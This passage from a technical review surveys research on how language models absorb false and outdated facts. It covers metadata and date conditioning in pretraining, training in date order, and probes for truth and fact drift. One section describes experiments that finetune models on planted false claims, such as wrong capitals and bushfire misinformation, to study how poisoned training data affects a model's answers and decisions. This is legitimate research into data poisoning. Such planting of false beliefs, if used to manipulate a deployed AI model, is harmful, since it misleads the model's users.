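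share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

A model that merely copies the proportions in its training text scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiments, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solutions a share of 59.0% and had a pairwise score of 87.4%. Three smaller models had shares below 50% and pairwise scores of 72% to 89%. Their low shares don't show a preference for error, because the share is biased downwards for very small models, which assign some probability to solutions that never occurred. With four random errors for every correct solution, the largest model still gave the correct ones a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from copying the proportions in the training data.

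When all the errors followed a single false rule, the correct solutions gained no advantage at any size. The old pairwise score was badly misleading in the experiment that was the main support for the original argument. When Krestnikov went from one false rule to two, picked at random for each problem, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, while the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

Larger models gave similar results. In one set of runs, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten errors the wrong solution contained, a pattern that a model can learn. These are the shares for models with 474 million weights:

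| Wrong solutions in the training text | Share of the correct solutions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 54.9% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.9% |
| Errors that follow a learnable pattern | 43.4% |
| None | 97.2% |

The ordering held in models with up to 3.08 billion weights. The correct solution still received more probability than the wrong one that the pattern selected, so the 43.4% doesn't mean that the models preferred the planted error. They may just have been less sure of their arithmetic. One single rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, fared worse than the others, and Krestnikov can't say why. Still, whether a model could predict the errors mattered more than how much space their rule took to store.

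The models' preference for consistent errors also rose quickly with repetition. When 60% of the solutions followed one false rule, the models preferred that rule in 72% of comparisons. These comparisons are fair here because the error has only one form. When Wikipedia paragraphs were altered so that "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo", the models showed no preference for the original text. Outdated pages about Harrow are just as consistent, so this mechanism wouldn't help a model choose newer pages over them.

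### Answers and the decisions built on them

Most of these tests ask a model about the planted claim more or less directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether false claims also affect a model's decisions. They finetuned eight models, ranging in size from Qwen2.5-0.5B (2024) to Kimi-Linear-48B (2025) and including Qwen3.5-9B (2026), on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false capital appeared in 1,000 added statements. They trained control models on matching statements with the true capital.

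The decision took the form of a game in which a fixed program had to find a given country's capital among eight cities. The program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was one of four named cities, and picked the city that best fit the answers. Because the program was fixed, any change in its choices had to come from the model's answers.

When prompted directly, the models trained on false claims favoured the false capital over the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, this training raised the rate at which the program chose the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over the controls. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 2.7%.

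Part of this gap comes from the way the two tests work. The direct test records only which capital scores higher, so a result of 100% need not mean the model is certain. The smaller Qwen2.5 models' training text contained 1,000 false statements and 465 true ones. A model that copied those proportions would favour the false capital every time but give it a probability of only about 0.68. The game can correct any single wrong answer, but a gap remains without that correction. On one question that separated the two capitals, Qwen2.5-0.5B leaned towards the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls. The direct prompts also resembled the training sentences, while the game tested the same fact in an unfamiliar way.

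Slocum and colleagues had found that planted claims carried over into related tasks, such as writing code for an oven. The training text may explain why their result differs from Tian and Rizoiu's, since they used thousands of varied documents, whereas Tian and Rizoiu repeated a few sentence patterns. When Slocum and colleagues made their documents less varied, direct answers hardly changed, but the claims spread less into related reasoning.

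False training also caused errors that checking only for the false capital would miss. Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, chose the right city on 88.1% of boards after truthful training and on 61.7% after false training, but choosing the false capital accounted for less than half of that drop. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program can choose a third city. Passing the direct test did not guarantee correct choices either. With 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-1.5B still favoured the true capital on the direct test in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases produced 12 of the 18 boards on which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

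Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one Qwen model by training it on the true capitals. In one version of the experiment, the false statements had replaced true ones. After correction, the model favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than guessing. A control model given the same correction scored 88.4%. The corrected model's yes-or-no answers had become close to random, and most of its errors were not the planted capitals.

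The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, and game accuracy after correction was 82.7%. The web is more like this case, because a false claim about a well-known fact rarely displaces every true one. Further training on text that left out the countries concerned raised the number of answers that began with the false city from 121 to 146 out of 165.

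A second study used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. Police had actually reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu finetuned a small model on text that included such posts (Qwen2.5-1.5B according to their appendix, though their main text names Qwen3.5). Of its 36 answers about the fires, 15 presented arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a fact-check that searched for the number would have missed the other eight. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the phrase "arrests for arson" produced the arrest story with either number, and 183 without the phrase never did. Putting the correct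 legal distinctions in the prompt removed the arrest story from all 12 answers tested.

### From finetuning to pretraining

Experiments like these are useful for showing that something can happen. Llama 3.3 70B learned false claims despite the notices, which refutes the idea that being able to recognise a falsehood always protects a model from learning it. The sizes of the effects are much harder to extrapolate to pretraining, because the claims are so concentrated in the finetuning data. The documents for one of Slocum's claims came to about 20 million tokens and made up half the documents in the run. Twenty million tokens would be about 0.0003% of the 5.9 trillion in Olmo 3's pretraining. In Tian and Rizoiu's capital experiments with the smaller Qwen2.5 models, false statements made up 21% to 35% of the text, although the bushfire posts made up under 2%.

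*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that finetuning a model on documents about a single false claim biases its hidden states towards that topic, and that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces the bias. Finetuning can also weaken unrelated abilities. After learning false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.39 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The control, which had learned true capitals, lost only 0.31 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the loss can't be attributed to the capitals being false.

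Labels may also work differently in pretraining. A label such as "Satire" appears on many unrelated stories, and other pages contradict what those stories claim. This is closer to the first stage of Krasheninnikov's experiment, where the model learned what the tags meant, than to Slocum and colleagues' disclaimer experiment, where every document on a topic carried the same notice. Warnings could therefore have more effect in pretraining than they did in the disclaimer experiment. They could also have less, because most web text has no such label, whereas Krasheninnikov's tags were on every definition.

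The experiments that trained models from scratch don't settle the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced a weak version of their effect in a tiny model trained only on number puzzles, and Krestnikov trained models only on mathematics and altered Wikipedia paragraphs. A closer test would add labels, such as web addresses, to ordinary pretraining text and compare the resulting model with one trained on the same text without the labels.

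## Training experiments that add web addresses and dates

In January 2025, Gao and colleagues tested a method called MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). For the first 90% of training, every document began with the name of the site it came from, in a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model could use this line to predict the text that followed, but it wasn't trained to predict the line itself. The last 10% of training used documents without addresses, to prepare the model for ordinary use, since people rarely put a web address before a question. The model's average score on ten standard tests was 56.7 with the full method, 55.7 with ordinary training, and 50.3 with MeCo but without the final stage.

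These models had 1.6 billion weights and were trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score of 56.7, so adding addresses cut the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues also saw gains in models with 0.6, 3 and 8 billion weights, all small by present standards, though they trained each model only once. On *TruthfulQA*, one of the ten tests, the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. This is weak evidence that the addresses made the model more truthful, because the ordinary model trained on more data scored 37.8%, and a gap of about three points on a test of this size could be chance.

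### What a model learns from an address

Gao and colleagues tested whether the site names themselves mattered by replacing each one with a random string, using the same string for all of a site's pages. The average score was still 56.7. Marking which documents belonged together was evidently enough, even without a recognizable name such as "wikipedia". Similarly, the model in Krasheninnikov's experiment learned what random source tags meant. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "gaming forum", worked almost as well (56.6), although they describe a document's content and not its origin.

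Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations, and the results fit both. The model may learn which sites are useful and give their text more weight, or it may just organise what it learns into clearer groups, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones. Only the first would amount to relying more on better sources.

In the experiment closest to a test of trust, a MeCo model was given a web address before each question. With the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, it answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. With the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, it answered 53.6% correctly, and with no address 54.7%. The model had clearly learned that different kinds of text follow the two addresses. But made-up addresses helped too. Adding an invented address suited to each test, such as "www.factquizmaster.com", raised the average over the ten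 tests from 56.7 to 57.2, so the model was responding at least partly to what a name suggests rather than to a site's record. The experiment also doesn't show that the model learned more from the trivia site than from the forum during training, because it tested only how an address before the question affects the answer.

### Labels that help and labels that hurt

Two follow-up studies from the Swiss university EPFL compared different labels by training models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. When five worked examples preceded each test question, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8, against 46.7 for the ordinary model. Without the examples, it averaged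 46.9 against 46.7. A rough quality rating and 576 topic and format labels brought no benefit. The team also found no benefit in their own run of MeCo, and suggested that differences in data, models and test software might explain this.

The labels may have failed because they were too rough. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same quality rating but kept its first decimal place instead of rounding it to 3, 4 or 5, and the average rose to 47.3. Free-form topic descriptions also reached 47.3, and full addresses reached 47.7. Adding the finer rating to the address brought no lasting gain. The rating estimates how educational a page is, not whether its claims are true.

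Some of the improvement may have little to do with sources. In the same study, five blank marker tokens, identical for every document, raised the average to 47.1. The model learned to use them differently for well-written and badly written documents, so it was inferring something about quality from the text alone. Part of the benefit of a full address comes from its ending, which often summarises the page, as in "/wiki/Bill_Gates", and gives the model words to copy. Still, the addresses taught the models something about authorship. A probe was more accurate at identifying which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article when it used the hidden states of a model trained with addresses than when it used those of an ordinary model.

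Labels can also make models perform worse. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars. Each string followed one of 32 combinations of rules, and in some runs half the training strings began with a label giving the full combination. They then gave the models the beginnings of new strings, without labels, and counted how often the models completed them grammatically.

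| Symbols in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with partial labels | Trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

The partial labels gave three of the five choices that made up a combination. When given only five symbols, the models trained with labels could barely complete a string. Probes of their hidden states suggested that this was because they had not inferred which rules the string followed, while the model trained without labels had made some progress. With longer prompts, the difference mostly disappeared. If labels often supply the answer during training, a model may not learn as well to infer it from a few words. Artificial grammars are very different from web pages, but the result is a reason for caution, because a question such as "Who runs Harrow?" is short and gives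 few clues to what kind of source should answer it.

These studies measured training speed, scores on general tests and, in Higuchi's case, grammar, but none directly measured whether a model favours claims from more reliable sources. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that came closer. It mixed invented biographies with unrelated text, and a special token before each biography helped the model memorise more of the facts. But the other text didn't contradict the biographies, so the experiment shows that a label can mark facts worth memorising, but not whether it helps a model choose between conflicting claims. A direct test would put conflicting claims on pages from careful and careless sites, train one model with the addresses and one without, and then ask both a plain question about the claims.

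### Naming the document behind a fact

Even if a model can't judge a source, it might be able to name it, so that a user could check the document's author and date. Khalifa and colleagues tried to teach TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, to name its sources. They continued its pretraining on 100,000 short documents of invented facts, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". Each document combined facts about two to four people and had an identifier made from their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then used half the documents to finetune the model to answer questions and add the right identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

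The position of the identifier mattered most. When it followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the new questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3% of those correct answers. That share fell to 39.8% when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers. When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of the document, the model mostly failed to cite correctly. Khalifa and colleagues think it had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to each fact. A single identifier at the end did work reasonably well if the model learned to answer, recite the rest of the document, and then give the identifier.

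The model achieved this only when it saw each document several times with its sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Putting identifiers after every sentence made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. During testing, software prevented the model from producing identifiers that didn't exist, so the 47.3% figure doesn't show how often it would otherwise have invented one.

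Each fact also appeared in only one original document, whereas the ferry story is on hundreds of websites. A model could correctly cite one of those copies without leading the user to the satirical site where the story began. To limit the burden of adding identifiers, Khalifa and colleagues suggest adding them only to sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues later put web addresses at the end of documents to try to speed up training, but the average score hardly changed (from 46.7 to 46.8). They did not test whether the model could cite pages from memory.

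### Dates before the text

Researchers had tried adding dates several years before MeCo. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues continued training T5, a 2019 Google model that fills in missing words, on sentences from news articles published between 2010 and 2018. They hid names and dates in the sentences for the model to restore. They trained one version with a label such as "year: 2014" before each sentence, and another on the same sentences without labels.

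They tested both on incomplete statements about facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for, and scored the overlap between the words of each answer and the correct one. For the years covered in training, the labels raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100 in a model with about 0.7 billion weights. The smallest model gained nothing, while one with 11 billion weights gained about two points over the whole test, which also included 2019 and 2020. These are small improvements on low scores, but individual answers show how the labels helped. Dhingra and colleagues picked out these examples because only the model with labels got them right:

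| Question | Year | Without year labels | With year labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heads the UK government? | 2011 | Theresa May | David Cameron |
| What position does Theresa May hold? | 2014 | Prime minister | Home secretary |
| Who heads New York City's government? | 2016 | Michael Bloomberg | Bill de Blasio |
| Who chairs the Federal Reserve? | 2019 | Janet Yellen | Jerome Powell |

The model without labels often gave the name that was most prominent across the whole training period, just as a model trained on undated text about Harrow would answer "Adams". Only 3.9% of the news sentences mentioned a year from that period, so the labels supplied an approximate date for nearly all the rest.

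The labels also made the model easier to update. Dhingra and colleagues trained it further on an equal mix of 2019 news and older articles. After 10,000 steps it performed as well as a model they had trained for 300,000 steps on all the years together, and it kept its older facts. The version without labels learned the new facts but lost some of the old ones. Labels also made the model's confidence better reflect which facts might go out of date. On questions about later years, its confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had stayed the same, though no version could predict the changes themselves.

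### Training in date order

A date label helps when the question includes a year, but people who want the current answer usually leave the year out. Another approach is to arrange the training text so that the newest facts come last. Zhao and Zhu tested this with invented biographies in which people changed jobs, cities and fields of study between 2000 and 2024. A typical record begins "In 2010, John Ivy Bi was born on" and then gives his birthplace, education and employer for that year. The smallest setting had 25,000 people with 1,000 records each. Zhao and Zhu trained models with 110, 350 and 682 million weights on the same records, either shuffled or with each person's records in date order. They made versions with a year on all, half or none of the records.

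Models trained on shuffled text could answer questions about any year. A model trained on text in date order learned each period as it came and then largely forgot it, and this repeated each time training went back to the year 2000. At the end of training, it knew the latest facts best.

The models trained in date order also took 27% to 58% fewer steps to update with a new fact, such as a change of employer, than the models trained in shuffled order. Zhao and Zhu trained a small set of extra weights on the new fact and counted the steps until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The difference persisted when the records had no years, and it was generally larger in the larger models.

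They explain the difference with a formula for the number of steps:

N ≈ D / (η × A × ‖g‖₁)

D is the initial gap between the two answers, ln P(old) − ln P(new). If a model gives "Adams" a probability of 0.6 and "Cole" 0.1, the gap is ln 6, or 1.79. The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss on the new answer with respect to every weight, so it measures how quickly that loss starts to fall. In the largest models trained without years, the gap was 1.10 times as large after ordered training as after shuffled training, but the slope was 2.40 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that the ordered model needs 1.10/2.40, or 46%, as many steps as the shuffled model. The measured figure was 42% (49 steps against 118). The formula is less accurate in other cases, such as the smallest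 models with a year on every record, where it predicts 51% and the measured figure was 73%. Across all the models, predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91, and the steeper slope accounted for most of the advantage of ordered training.

Training in date order kept the model up to date but made it forget the past, so Zhao and Zhu shuffled the older records and put only those from the most recent years in date order. The resulting model accurately answered dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present, and it still needed 16% to 44% fewer update steps than a fully shuffled one. They then briefly trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google model from 2024, on additional text arranged in this way. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. Ordinary pretraining does not train a model to favor current facts when answering such questions.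 But the additional text consisted of tidy records about people, each with a known date, unlike most web pages.

### Models that stop at a given year

Some researchers have built models that contain no text from after a chosen date. Economists need such models to test forecasts, because asking a model to predict a market crash it has already read about isn't a fair test. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) trains a series of models from scratch with strict limits on the dates of the text, because further training on old text doesn't solve the problem for a model that has already seen later text in pretraining.

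He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a model for every year from 1999 to 2024. They had only 7 billion tokens of suitable text from before 2000, so they trained one of their first models on it more than 70 times over. They then added 65 billion tokens from later years in date order. Their text-generating models were better at choosing sensible endings for sentences than a 2019 GPT-2 model of similar size, but GPT-2 is weak by today's standards.

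He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, turned these models into chatbots and asked each to continue a dated list of US presidents. No model named the winner of an election after its cutoff. For earlier elections, the models were right in 67 of 83 cases. The models for 2008 and 2009 wrongly named George W. Bush as the president who took office in 2009. Those for 2010 to 2014 correctly named Barack Obama, but every model from 2015 onwards named Bush again. Training in date order may have erased the earlier fact, as it did in Zhao and Zhu's experiment, although the team had also changed the mix of text by adding Common Crawl pages from 2013. The models were weak chatbots. An automatic judge preferred the 2024 version's answers to those of a small Qwen model only 17% of the time, though the Qwen model had trained on about 31 times as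 much text.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that the topics and wording of web training text change steadily over the years, and that performance drops more when models are trained on old text and tested on new text than the other way round.

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, tried to keep the periods separate without giving up the knowledge of any of them. They trained six models of 480 million weights, each on pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about 2018, their system switches off the models for later periods and combines the predictions of the rest, so that

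P(next token) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

where the weights w add up to 1. In the best versions, another small network chooses the weights to suit the question. On about 10,000 multiple-choice questions about changing facts, these versions scored about 3% higher than single models with some 3 billion weights from the Falcon, Qwen and Llama families, which read the year in the prompt. Dividing the text had a cost, however. The combined system averaged 49.6% on eight general tests, against 52.5% for one model trained on all the pages together. For a question about 2024 the system switches nothing off, so the 2013–2014 model still contributes, and the system depends on the weights to favour newer information.

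### Finding out when a text was written

All these methods need a date for every document, but the easiest date to get for a web page is often the wrong one. Faro and colleagues sorted pages by the date a crawler collected them, which guarantees that no period contains text written after it ended. They acknowledge that crawlers also collect old pages, so current facts can be underrepresented even in the newest of their two-year periods.

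Publication dates are better but harder to get. Dhingra and colleagues took them from the web addresses or code of news articles, which include them more often than other pages do. Recorded publication dates can also be wrong, as He and colleagues warn, for example when someone digitises printed material. Even a correct publication date may not match the facts in the text, because an article from 2018 can describe events of 1990 or plans for 2020. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their labels and leave dating individual sentences to later work.

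Republished claims are even harder to date. Suppose a business directory copies Harrow's 2022 profile in 2026 and puts the new date at the top. The publication date is correct, but a model trained with year labels would learn from this page that Adams runs Harrow in 2026. Training in date order could make the error worse, because the copy would be among the last pages about the company in the training sequence. To date the claim correctly, the software preparing the text would have to identify the directory entry as a copy and trace it to the 2022 original, which may no longer be online.

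## Measurements inside models: how facts are stored and whether their age is marked

Most of the experiments so far judged a model by its answers. If a model answers "Adams", we can't tell from the answer alone whether it never learned that Cole runs Harrow or learned it and still gives the older name. To find out, researchers examine the numbers in the model's hidden states. They can test what information a hidden state contains, and they can alter the state to see whether the answer changes. Both tests are needed because a hidden state can contain information that never affects what the model writes.

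### How a model recalls a fact

A model processes text in a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. Each layer updates a token's hidden state in two steps. First, attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the result without drawing on other tokens.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, recalls facts. They gave it the start of a sentence about where the Space Needle is and added random noise to the numbers representing the landmark's name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring a state from the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought back the answer, and most of this effect came through the MLPs. Replacing a hidden state with one from another run to see whether the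 answer changes is now called activation patching.

A year later, Mor Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens in two similar models and described recall as a sequence of steps. For the prompt "Harrow's chief executive is", MLPs in the early and middle layers enrich the hidden state at "Harrow" with many things the model has learned about the company, such as its products and managers. Information about the relation, "chief executive", moves to the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention at that token extracts the matching name from the enriched state. This account does not require the names to come with dates. If most training sentences about Harrow had no dates, the enriched state could include Adams, Baker and Cole together.

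Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where patching locates a fact is a poor guide to the layer where changing the weights works best, which matters for the knowledge-editing methods developed from Meng's work. The position in the prompt where the year affects the answer also differs between models. Elbadry and colleagues patched hidden states between pairs of questions that differed only in the year and had different right answers. In Llama-2 and an early Mistral model, both from 2023, patching the state at the name of the country or organisation restored nearly all of the right answer's lead. In four models from 2024, it restored about 1% or less, and the year took effect at the last token of the prompt instead. They attribute this to the format of the newer chat models, which puts a few extra tokens before the answer where information about the year can gather.

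### Probes and the search for a truth direction

Patching tests what a hidden state does. To find out what it contains, researchers train a probe, which computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and a constant b, then uses σ to turn the sum into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, and moving h in that direction raises the probability.

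A common measure of a probe's accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for outdated facts gives two outdated facts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two current facts scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The outdated fact scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an outdated and a current fact, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order.

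In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones. They ran simple statements about the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words through Meta's Llama-2 models, which had up to 70 billion weights. In the two larger models, a probe trained only on number comparisons was more than 95% accurate at telling right translations from wrong ones, so the activations for true statements on both topics must have had something in common.

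The common feature that the truth probes detected was more than plausible wording, although a true statement is often also the more probable text. Negation can make the more probable text false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, Llama-2 assigns the highest probability of any country to France. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on sets of negated statements like this.

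Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used this information. They asked it to label the statement that Chicago is in Canada as true or false, then replaced some of its hidden states with those from the same prompt about Toronto. States from the end of the statement pushed the model towards "TRUE", which suggests that they encoded whether the whole statement was true. The researchers then shifted those states along a truth direction found from statements about cities. A score of 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. In the largest model, the shift scored 0.81 at making false translations pass as true and 0.95 at making true ones pass as false. But a direction derived from probable and improbable text also scored 0.68 at making false translations pass as true, which the researchers could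 not explain.

Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the direction may reflect what people commonly believe rather than what is true, because every statement in the main tests was uncontroversial. With outdated facts and popular jokes, the problem is that the two can differ. A model that has read 600 sentences naming Adams and 100 naming Cole could well place "Adams runs Harrow" on the true side.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found further limits in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes at every layer of four models from 2024 with 2 to 9 billion weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but those from layers 4 to 10 got negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0. These early probes had evidently learned a surface feature, perhaps whether the city and country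 belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, but truth directions became unreliable when the model had to work out an answer in several steps, for example by counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction.

More capable models may have more consistent truth directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested models up to Llama-3.1-70B and found consistent directions only in the stronger ones. Its probes for simple statements also worked on short question answering, but it cautions that probes may measure something other than truth and that their causal role is unclear. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied small models and found that the larger the share of facts a model can't produce, the further a single direction falls behind a full probe. A single direction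 therefore seems to capture least when the model can't produce many of the facts, which is when a check on it would be most useful.

### Facts that change after the cutoff

A statement can be out of date even if it is reasonable for the model to treat it as true. Elbadry and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff. They wrote 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, covering heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners, and took the dates from Wikidata. They count a fact as drifted if the person or organisation in that role in April 2026 differs from the one at the cutoff.

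Combining this label with the model's answer gives their five categories. For a question about who runs Harrow in 2026, they would apply as follows:

| Model's answer | Cutoff at the end of 2024 | Cutoff at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cole | A lucky guess, outside the five categories | Stable-correct |
| Baker | Obsolete-current | Anachronism |
| Adams | Stale recall | Anachronism |
| Someone who never had the job | Confabulation | Outside the five categories |

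Elbadry and colleagues tested six chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 9 billion weights. They trained probes on the hidden state at the start of each answer and tested them on facts left out of training. They also removed questions about years before the cutoff, because a probe could otherwise score well by detecting a recent year in the question. The probes' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.93 on the remaining questions, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 when all years were included. Methods that measure confidence or correctness averaged only 0.49 to 0.56. In an extended dataset, probes trained on 17 kinds of fact had an average AUROC of 0.82 on an eighteenth kind.

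A model's training data can't include changes that happened after its training ended, so its hidden states can't record that Baker left Harrow in 2025. At most, they can reflect reasons to expect a change. The probe therefore presumably measures how likely a fact is to have changed.

Elbadry and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea, in which the only clue is how often the fact used to change. Their formula is

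s = 1 − e^(−ρ(t − τ))

where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff τ, and t is the year in the question. If a company changed its chief executive twice in the ten years before the cutoff, ρ is 0.2, and for a question two years after the cutoff the score is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 0.33. This formula needs no access to the model at all, yet its AUROC was 0.709, better than any of the confidence methods. The drift probes scored 0.905 on the same questions, which covered 92% of the total. The other 8% concerned facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, where the formula can't rank anything, and there the probes scored 0.777.

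So past frequency alone can't explain the probes' success. But the formula leaves out other clues that a model may have read, such as how long someone had been in office, when the next election was due or whether an owner was looking for a buyer. The probes also did better on facts that a large public collection of training text often mentions near a date, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the quarter of facts with the most such mentions and 0.782 for the quarter with the fewest. This fits the idea that the probes depend on what a model has read about timing.

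Another test compared pairs of models on facts that had changed between their two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of cases, although the questions were identical. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on what each model has learned and not just on the question. That may be right, since news of an appointment in a model's training data is a good reason to predict no further change soon. But the percentages probably overstate the case. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the scores may not be on the same scale. The largest comparison also used 985 questions, more than the roughly one-fifth of the dataset set aside for testing, so it may have included facts on which the probes had been trained.

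The drift signal was largely separate from the model's confidence. Each drift probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to those of the correctness and uncertainty probes, and removing ten correctness directions from the hidden states changed the drift probe's AUROC by at most 0.006. A model can have high confidence in an outdated name, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is out of date. In a simulation where a system could check only 20% of its answers against dated records, the drift probe found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the past-frequency formula and 45% for a measure of the model's uncertainty.

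A second probe distinguished stale recalls (names that had once been right) from confabulations (names that matched no record) with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, so the hidden states differed between the two. However, the Qwen model produced only 18 stale recalls.

It is less clear whether the models use any of this when they answer. Elbadry and colleagues took the average difference between the hidden states for stale recalls and those for correct answers. Removing this direction from Llama-2's hidden states changed none of 300 answers. Adding it sharply lowered the score of the outdated name but barely changed that of the current one. Amplifying this direction can therefore affect an answer, but Llama-2's answers don't normally seem to depend on it. The drift probe reads a different direction, so the test doesn't show whether a model uses the drift signal.

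### When the newer fact loses to the older one

Elbadry's drifted facts changed after the cutoff, so the model could not have learned the new answers. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which the model had learned both answers but still preferred the older one. The paper calls this parametric temporal conflict.

They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, dated 2010 to 2024, and tested four base models from 2024: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. For each change, they compared the probability of the old and new names after a plain question ("Who is the chief executive of Harrow?") and after a dated one ("As of 2026, who was the chief executive of Harrow?"). A case counted as a conflict if the old name was more probable without the date and the new name was more probable with it. The new name also had to have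 a probability of about 5% or more per token after the dated question. This threshold was meant to exclude cases in which the model hadn't learned the new name and both names were improbable.

Conflicts made up 4.1% of the changes that passed the filter in the smallest model and 10.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the old name for roughly 4,700 of all 8,746 changes, but only 596 of these counted as conflicts. In the rest, the date didn't lead the model to the newer name or the model gave that name too little probability to pass the filter.

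In the conflict cases, a short prefix such as "In 2026:" made the model prefer the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. These figures may overstate the prefix's general effect, because Hossain and colleagues had selected cases where a very similar hint had already worked. An instruction to give "the current, most up-to-date fact", without a date, worked in only 15% to 42% of the same cases. This fits the earlier argument that next-word prediction doesn't teach a model to read a missing date as "now".

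Hossain and colleagues then looked for the preference inside the models. They took the hidden state at the last token of the dated question and patched it into the same position in the undated one. At the best layer, this switched the preference to the newer name in 72% to 85% of conflict cases. In Llama and Mistral, however, the best layer was at or near the end of the network, where the last token's hidden state nearly determines the next word, so a switch there reveals little about where the preference arises.

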